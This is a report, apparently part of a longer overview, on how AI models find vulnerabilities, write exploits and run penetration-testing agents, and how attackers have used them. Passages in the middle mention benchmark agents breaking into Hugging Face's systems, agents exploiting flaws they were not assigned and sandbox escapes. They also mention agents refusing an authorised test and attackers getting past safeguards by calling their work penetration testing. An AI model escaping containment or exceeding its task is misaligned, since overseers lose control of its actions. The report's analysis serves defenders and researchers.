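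The formula uses the same checking time for every candidate, but obvious nonsense is quicker to reject than a detailed report about a real but harmless bug. Suppose that 5% of reports are real and that an experienced maintainer can dismiss each of the others in half an hour. Each confirmed flaw then takes 12.5 hours, made up of three hours to check the real report and 19 half-hours to dismiss the others. If 11% are real but the other reports are all good enough to need three hours each, a confirmed flaw takes 27 hours. The second set of reports is better but takes maintainers more than twice as long per vulnerability. This may be why Stenberg called the project's current problem, a large number of good reports, "much harder" than the problem of false ones.

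The curl maintainers also want to know about ordinary bugs. At three hours per report, checking the 45 reports from OSS-Scanner would have taken 135 hours, which is 27 hours per vulnerability but only 3.3 hours per real problem. Most of those problems are useless to an attacker, but an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw and doesn't have to read the other reports or explain why they are wrong.

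### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in one library's code, and a new version fixes it. Models have also found weaknesses in the mathematical methods that such libraries implement. A weakness in a method can affect every program that uses it, however well the program is written.

RSA is one of the most common methods for digital signatures and encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work them out can sign documents as the key's owner. Longer keys make this harder. Modern systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits, but some old ones still use 1,024.

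In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. One forges signatures, and the other factors keys to recover their primes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that larger keys remain secure. The attacks are still difficult. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says that the computation needed fell 3.5-fold, but that a single forgery takes four billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that would take 46 days.

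Earlier that autumn, AI had helped set two factoring records. On 3 September, a team at the AI company Cognition used its coding agent to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit number published as a challenge, in about three weeks. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), this took roughly $400,000 in computing. The team used a known algorithm, and the AI built and ran the software faster than people would have. The same paper estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million, which a government could afford but the glassware group could not. A 2,048-bit key is still about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

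Mythos Preview had also produced new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers, and another against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Human experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model found its HAWK attack in 60 hours at a cost of $100,000. Neither attack affects systems in use, because HAWK is a candidate for a future standard and the AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

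On 2 December 2026, three American government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The announcement caused some alarm, but experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms. Replacing an algorithm takes much longer than patching a library, because the systems at both ends of a connection have to support the new one.

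### Why patches fall behind

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported to maintainers an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws from its search of open-source software. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

The small number of patches, which Schneier found strange, has ordinary explanations. Anthropic was still early in the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and it may have missed some patches that were released without announcement. Anthropic also admits that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down.

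Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that already have patches, it is probably too low, because it leaves out the difficult ones that are still unpatched.

A company can speed up the search for vulnerabilities by paying for more computing power, but repairs depend on people who know the code. A maintainer has to reproduce the problem, understand its cause and change the code without breaking anything that relies on it. If models find ten flaws a week in a program and its maintainers can repair four, the backlog grows by six every week.

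Models can write patches too. Some of the patches that came with the OSS-Scanner reports were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Companies seem to find it easier to patch their own code. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to customers not having to go through volunteers.

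Curl's security team had seven members in September 2025, when Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that three or four reports arrived each week. In late October 2026, the project received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At three hours each, ten reports take 30 hours a day to check, or more than four hours for each member of a team of seven, not counting repairs.

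The curl project has kept up better than many could. Its October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities and came out after six weeks instead of the usual eight, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. One of the flaws it fixed could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer, though only after a long series of unlucky circumstances. But Stenberg says the main maintainers are overloaded. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a fix is available.

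Keeping a flaw secret may also protect users less than it used to. Stenberg says in his talk that curl gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code. If two honest researchers can independently find a flaw in the same month, an attacker can find it too. The 90-day disclosure custom works best when nobody else is likely to find the flaw during that time.

Developers and users still have work to do after a patch is written. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl's fixes are announced, researchers use their models to search for gaps in them and for similar mistakes elsewhere, and attackers can do the same. Users also have to install each new version. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many patches as usual, which improves the software but gives customers more to install. Organisations were already falling behind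 on installing patches in 2025, according to Verizon's data.

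## Turning a vulnerability into a working attack

A typical vulnerability report contains a description of the flaw and an input that makes the program crash. That is enough for a maintainer to fix the flaw, but an attacker who sent the same input to the glassware firm's server would only crash it. To get in, the attacker needs an exploit that makes the server do something useful to them, such as run their own program.

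### From a crash to control

Many crashes come from memory errors, which an attacker usually has to exploit in stages. A few misplaced bytes may let the attacker read parts of the program's memory, then change them, and finally run new code. Some flaws can't be used to run new code, however skilled the attacker is.

Modern systems make each stage harder. The operating system loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so attackers can't know in advance where to find what they want to change. Browsers run code from web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions, so an attacker who takes control inside it still can't read the user's files. Escaping the sandbox often requires another flaw, so a full attack on a browser may combine several.

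Every extra step in an exploit is another chance to fail. If three steps each work 80% of the time, the whole exploit works about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A failed attempt may also crash the server, and then an administrator will probably investigate.

An exploit that works on the attacker's test machine may still fail on the victim's. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, can behave so differently with another version or setting that the exploit needs a different approach. The glassware group could install the same kind of server at home, but it would have to guess many of the firm's settings.

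Logic flaws avoid most of these difficulties. If a programmer forgot to check whether a user may open a file, an attacker only has to request the file.

### A zero-day that criminals probably developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Some prominent criminals were working together and planned to use it against many victims at once.

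The exploit bypasses two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The flaw is in the program's logic, where the developer included a case that lets the user in without the second check. An attacker still needs a valid username and password, so the criminals would have had to steal or buy those first. If the glassware firm had used this tool, an administrator's stolen username and password would have been enough to get in.

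Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no record of their requests and had to judge from the exploit's code whether a model had helped write it. The exploit is a script with a textbook layout, detailed help menus and many explanatory notes like those in teaching material. It also contains a severity score that Google believes a model made up. The score is probably the best clue, because a criminal writing a private tool has little reason to rate the severity of the flaw it exploits.

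Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is stronger, because a person could have noticed the exception while reading the code and then asked a model for a script, which would have contained the same notes. Google points out that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, which fuzzers and static analysis tend to miss, but people can spot it too.

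Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the plan, and says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. There are no known victims, so nobody knows how well the exploit would have worked. The case is good evidence that criminals can get a usable zero-day with a model's help. It is weak evidence that they can break into a well-protected browser, because this was a logic flaw and the criminals didn't have to get past memory protections or a sandbox.

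### APT45's bulk checking

Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and check whether published demonstration exploits worked. Many such exploits are unreliable or work only on one version, and sorting them by hand is slow and tedious. Google thinks APT45 built a larger and more reliable collection of exploits than would have been practical without AI.

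A collection like this helps attackers when they come across an unfamiliar network. If the glassware group had found an out-of-date server and already had a tested exploit for it, the group could have used the exploit that day. Google doesn't connect the checking to any particular intrusion, so its effect on victims is unknown.

Google also saw attackers test agents on deliberately vulnerable systems. This suggests they wanted their exploits to work reliably before using them on real targets.

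### The students' exploit workshop

The operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 went further and searched for new flaws. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha. Anthropic identified two students among several operators, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point describes the workshop as the work of two undergraduates. They were not beginners, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

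The group had Claude examine the software inside network appliances, such as the devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Agents took the software apart, identified possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. They then tried each exploit on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. The finished exploits went into a private collection. The agents kept notes between sessions and continued working while their owners were away.

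One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible appliance zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but it says the group had working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations around the world. Separate research on a major security product, of a type companies install to detect intruders, found several unknown vulnerabilities that the group confirmed in its lab.

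The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels, and Anthropic does not link any of these three intrusions to a particular zero-day. The workshop clearly made exploits, but they may have contributed little to the group's break-ins.

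The same report describes a French-speaking hacktivist whose AI-written exploit can be linked more directly to its victims. The hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and to build a test setup for it in the same session. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password. It worked on at least four victims' sites, even though it depended on timing, which usually makes an exploit less reliable.

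### What the benchmarks measure

Attackers rarely publish their failures, so these cases don't show how often a model succeeds. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models.

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, they give an agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to write an exploit that runs code on the target and retrieves a secret value. Another agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

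In May 2026, with a two-hour limit and the main protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, so protections that predate these models stopped most of the exploits.

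In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started from five lines of code that crashed a developer version of V8 but produced only a harmless error message in the normal version. It found a way to trigger the underlying flaw in the normal version too, then built on it in stages until it could run its own code. It could no longer do so when the researchers switched the protections back on.

The official scores exclude successes in which the agent used a different flaw from the one it was given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value on 226 tasks, but used a different flaw on 69 of them. GPT-5.5 did this on 90 of its 210. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the totals of 226 and 210 are closer to what matters for an attack.

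The time limit also limited the best model's results. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well beyond two hours. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per successful exploit when failures are included.

*ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 known flaws, all in V8, but gives credit for partial progress. In May 2026, publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and make it crash, but rarely got further. Only one, GPT-5.5, took control of the program, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41.

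### Scores in September 2026

Four months later, ExploitBench was too easy for the best model. The scores for the first three tests below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, and those for the other two come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety report.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
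| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench (almost all zero-days) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

OpenAI suspects the 100% score is inflated, because Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used another published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and also used two zero-days it had found during the test.

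Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%. The original benchmark combines the best results from five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes the new results as how often the model managed to run its own code. Comparing Astra with its predecessor on the new flaws is more reliable, and Astra scored seven times as high.

The ExploitGym scores are also hard to compare with those from May. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could work. The revised version keeps the agents offline. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents taking the earlier test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

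Newer models have appeared since, including Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### How the tests differ from real attacks

In most of these benchmarks, the agent starts with information that a real attacker would have to find: that a flaw exists, where it is and often how to trigger it. It usually has the source code, which the makers of commercial products rarely publish. It can also restart the target after a crash, and no administrator is watching.

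Missing source code is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

Other conditions make the tests harder than real work. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task and gave the agents no special tools for writing exploits. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. V8 and the Linux kernel are also among the hardest targets, and a real attacker can pick an easier product. This may be why GTG-10007 did so well with models below the Mythos class. Anthropic found no Mythos-class models in any of its hacking cases. GTG-10007 also let its agents keep trying for far longer than two hours.

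To test Astra in more realistic conditions, OpenAI's security experts asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then realised that their test copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release. In the operating system, Astra took up to 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

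Partly because of these results, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. Irregular, an outside company that ran the FrontierCyber tests, found Astra less successful. Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two teams may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra internet access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it offline. OpenAI has withheld the product names to protect users, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy.

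Most attackers can't use these abilities freely either. OpenAI and Wang and colleagues ran their main tests without the providers' usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had used any tools. The version of Astra that OpenAI released to the public refuses to write even demonstration exploits. Attackers therefore get less than the scores suggest unless they get around the safeguards or use a model without them.

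### Are attackers exploiting flaws sooner?

If models make exploits quicker to write, attackers should start using newly published flaws sooner. Several security companies have reported that this is happening, but they measure it in different ways.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7: median time from publication to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Rapid7: mean time from publication to CISA's list | 61 days | 28.5 days (2025) |
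| VulnCheck: median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

Rapid7 and VulnCheck, which both sell information about vulnerabilities, disagree about how much AI has helped attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports Rapid7's view that AI and automation helped attackers speed up in 2025. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) argues that AI's effect has been "real but modest" and that the warnings about it were overhyped.

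Their medians differ so much partly because they use different lists. VulnCheck's is much longer and includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication. VulnCheck also runs vulnerable machines as decoys. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 flaws on them, and only 12 of those are on CISA's list. Rapid7's figures also depend on how quickly CISA updates its list, so they could fall because CISA became faster.

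Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) summarises a finding by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, that the average time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days. This means that attackers on average struck a week before the flaw was public or had a patch. The average can only be negative because of zero-days, and a few that attackers used for months before anyone noticed could lower it considerably. Writing exploits faster for known flaws would only bring the average close to zero, even if a model turned every patch into an exploit within a minute.

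### How much of the change is due to AI

The timing makes it less likely that AI caused most of the speed-up. Rapid7's and Mandiant's figures describe 2025, but as late as May 2026, most public models could not write a complete exploit for V8 even when they had the patch. Epoch AI, a research group, dates a big jump in exploit-writing ability to Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 and was unavailable to most attackers.

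Models could still have helped exploit easier flaws in 2025. Website software accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, and much of it is far less protected than a browser. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench, an older test in which models exploit known flaws, because recent models score too close to the maximum. So the V8 results don't rule out that models have helped exploit the flaws attackers use most, but nobody has shown that they have.

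The timing of attacks in VulnCheck's data also fits poorly with the idea that language models shortened the median time to exploitation. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, much the same as in comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), and the share exploited by publication day fell. The shorter median must therefore come mostly from flaws that attackers took up later, whereas a model that writes exploits quickly should mainly increase the number of attacks in the first days and weeks.

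The median time from publication to first exploitation can also fall without attackers working faster. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws 0, 0, 10, 30, 120, 200, 400, 800 and 1,500 days after publication. The median is 120 days. If the two flaws with the longest delays were missing from the next year's list, the median would drop to 30 days, even though attackers took just as long to exploit the others. The median can also drop when many new flaws are published, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is then recent. The number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in six months, while the number newly exploited grew by 10%. Models found some of the new flaws, so AI may have lowered the median this way even if it wrote no exploits.

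Better detection could have the same effect. Garrity counted 79 organisations that were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. If more organisations watch for attacks, they will notice the first one earlier. He also links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to security companies starting to catalogue many more flaws in WordPress add-ons.

Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in that period (1.4%). This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders find and disclose, but it doesn't show whether attackers use AI to write exploits, because nobody recorded whether they had used a model on any of the other flaws.

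AI probably explains only a small part of the shortening up to mid-2026, because most of the reported change either came before models could write difficult exploits or has other plausible causes. But VulnCheck's figures end in June 2026, and evidence of exploitation often turns up months late, so the figures barely cover the period after Mythos Preview and don't cover Astra at all.

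## Penetration-testing agents and their use by attackers

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to only one machine. The rest of an intrusion is largely a series of small decisions about where to look next, and penetration testers make the same decisions in their authorised work. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have built agents to automate some of those decisions. By autumn 2026, criminals and state hackers were using several of these agents against real victims.

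### How a testing agent works

Suppose the glassware firm hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could reach its customer database. The tester might use a chatbot to collect public information about the firm, explain an unfamiliar error message or draft the final report. A testing agent does more of the job itself, and a typical one has five parts.

The first part of a penetration-testing agent is a planner, which turns the assignment into tasks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a research agent in which a supervising model gives each task to a sub-agent, with instructions written for that task. The second part is a set of existing security tools, such as network scanners, which the sub-agents use to do the technical work.

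The third part is a record of what the agent has learned. ARTEMIS keeps a task list and notes, and splits long jobs into sessions. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears the model's input and continues from the summary. The fourth part checks each finding. In ARTEMIS, a separate module tries to reproduce each supposed flaw and removes duplicates before anyone sees them. Finally, the agent writes a report with evidence so the client can confirm and fix each problem.

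Attackers can use nearly all of a penetration-testing agent unchanged. Even the test report is useful to them, as a list of ways into the victim's network. A tester's permission exists only in a contract and in the instructions that limit the agent to certain systems, and an attacker can write different instructions. Some agents ask a person to approve risky steps, but Happe and colleagues point out that this only prevents accidents, because a criminal will approve them.

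Besides saving labour, agents can help a red team do its job of imitating real attackers. In *The evolving role of the red team*, Google expects attackers to have agents carry out attacks for them. A test by one person at human speed would then be poor preparation for a real attack.

### From PentestGPT to ARTEX

PentestGPT, a research tool from 2023, suggested steps for a person to carry out, and Lin and colleagues still class it as semi-autonomous. Fully autonomous agents became practical once models could call other software reliably. They improved again in early 2025 with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Happe and colleagues, prototypes such as cochise and Incalmo could then match junior testers.

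Companies also began to sell such agents. XBOW offers a closed commercial one, and Amazon's cloud division released its own in March 2026. Developers published many others as open-source software. In November 2026, Miessler, who also keeps the list of AI-assisted attacks, counted 154 open-source harnesses for offensive work.

| Public framework | What it does | Reported use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
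| HexStrike | Chooses and runs existing security tools | Reconnaissance against two East Asian targets |
| Strix | Uses several agents to find and confirm vulnerabilities | The same two targets |
| PentAGI | Runs attacks with several agents | Attacks on organisations, with few public details |
| CyberStrikeAI | Combines planning, attack tools, human oversight and evidence | At least 19 organisations, mostly in Japan, and schools or universities elsewhere |
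| ARTEX | Directs a team of agents using a model the user chooses | Financial firms, cloud customers and hundreds of other organisations |

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on the live computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professional testers $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS and six existing agents received the same kind of computer and were allowed to attack the same systems. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

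The researchers scored each tester by adding up the technical complexity and severity of the flaws found:

Score = sum of (complexity + severity) over all findings

Severity was worth from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity combined the difficulty of finding the flaw with the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, if finding a critical flaw were worth 3 points and exploiting it 5, a full exploit would earn 16 points (3 + 5 + 8) and a confirmation 10 (3 − 1 + 8).

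| Tester | Reports submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
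| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have ranked third by number of valid findings, because it found nine and two professionals found 13 each. The version that ran on GPT-5 alone outscored five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points.

The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, an earlier research agent. Yet on Cybench, a set of single-machine security puzzles, GPT-5 scored about the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and persist on a large network. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours.

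The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, another research agent, refused the task. Incalmo, one of the two prototypes said to match junior testers, got stuck in early reconnaissance because its sequence of tasks was too rigid for this network. Success on a laboratory network therefore may not predict success on a real one.

### Where the agents and the people failed

ARTEMIS struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS reached the same page but reported only minor configuration mistakes and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful. The server had answered each attempt with an apparently normal page, which a person looking at the screen would have immediately recognized as the login page.

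The professionals gave up on an old server because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its control page. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected without a browser and got in. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

The researchers then picked four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once, but needed the most detailed hint for one. The researchers infer that ARTEMIS could carry out these attacks but often failed to recognise the opportunity. ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each test, so the results for any one flaw may be partly luck.

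The ten professionals also missed many flaws. Together they found 49, but none of them found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. A single ten-hour test of a network this size leaves many flaws undiscovered, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

### What $18 an hour buys

Lin and colleagues say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which ran on GPT-5 alone, came in the middle of the ranking, and the version that nearly won cost $59 an hour.

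These figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the time of the research team, which had someone watching the agents at all times. The $60 is roughly an average American tester's salary divided by working hours. False reports add to the cost because the client has to check them. The table assumes that the model fees were spread evenly over the 16 hours, and that an employee who costs $60 an hour spends one hour checking each report.

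| Tester | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional | $87 | $149 |

The agents' price advantage almost disappears once the cost of checking their work is included. An attacker would save more, because if a login doesn't work, the attacker loses only a few seconds and the agent can try something else.

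The study also made the agents' job easier because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to build on what they found. The study included only ten professionals, and the ranking could easily have been different with another ten.

### Comparisons since then

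The models in the ARTEMIS study date from 2025, and the same design would probably do better with current ones. Happe and colleagues ask whether off-the-shelf models can now beat human testers, but most of the 2026 results they cite don't compare models with people. XBOW reported a success rate of 84.62% on its own benchmark, and cochise improved greatly on its own earlier results.

In June 2025, XBOW reached first place, ahead of human testers, on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the ranking reflects the work of both people and software. The leaderboard also doesn't account for hours or money spent, so an agent that tests many websites at once can outrank a person who is better at testing any one of them.

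### HexStrike, Strix and CyberStrikeAI in attackers' hands

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker, probably linked to China, who used HexStrike and Strix against a Japanese technology company and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined HexStrike with a memory system that stored the information HexStrike gathered about the target's systems and how they were connected. HexStrike used this record to choose its next reconnaissance tool, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. Google does not say that the attacker broke into either target.

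In October, the security company TrendAI analysed three servers that attackers had left exposed, one of which held CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The attacker had divided the work, from reconnaissance to copying out data, among 44 agents, and the platform also made fake login pages in Japanese. It checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence, as a tester would for a client. These checks alone do not show that the organisations were breached.

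On the other two servers, people had done more of the work. One attacker used a model to speed up planning and tool development, and stole land records, passwords and email from a mapping server that still had its default password. The other, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns between January and October and seems to have used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases were connected. It says that AI lets attackers do more work, but that they are still looking for systems left unsecured.

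The evidence of what CyberStrikeAI can do inside a network is better. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in November that attackers had used it after breaking into educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. They went from reconnaissance to control of the victim's whole Windows domain, the system that manages its accounts and computers, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026).

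### ARTEX

A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX contains no model of its own, and attackers most often connected it to DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI says these models had no observable safeguards when a user presented the work as penetration testing.

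Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Vehent (2026) recounts in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX files and session records on the attackers' servers. The attackers had found services that gave out customer data without properly checking who was asking. They then repeated the requests in bulk and took personal information on about 67,000 people. Vehent stresses that the recent ARTEX campaigns needed neither the most advanced models nor zero-days, and that an AI company can't stop such attacks by closing accounts when attackers run open-weight models themselves.

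Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, for an attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers used stolen credentials from ConnectWise's backup service, which already had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. According to the FBI, they could reach more than 2,250 customer environments.

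It is hard to tell how much of this attack required an agent. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Nearly 98% of the activity consisted of replies that the account was locked, so most of the attempts had no chance of working, and an ordinary script could have made them. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, reports that the company's own data is consistent with Microsoft's account and describes scripted tools steered by a person. Microsoft also says most of the group's targeting failed.

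Attackers took up these tools quickly. In September, Google described only the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from prompts to agents. By 30 October, it had published advice on defending against such agents in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). A month later, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), the agency's view is that the frameworks use the same techniques as before but work faster and try more victims and routes.

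The total number of intrusions is unknown. Reed (2026), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI*, notes that Google gives no count. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet in early November, but some may belong to authorised testers or hobbyists.

These attacks are fairly easy to notice. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42 found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that, according to Google, the tools trade stealth for speed. The FBI warns that an alert may still come too late for defenders to react. But in one intrusion it describes, security software on the victim's machines blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the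 servers that manage the network's accounts.

### Should these tools be public?

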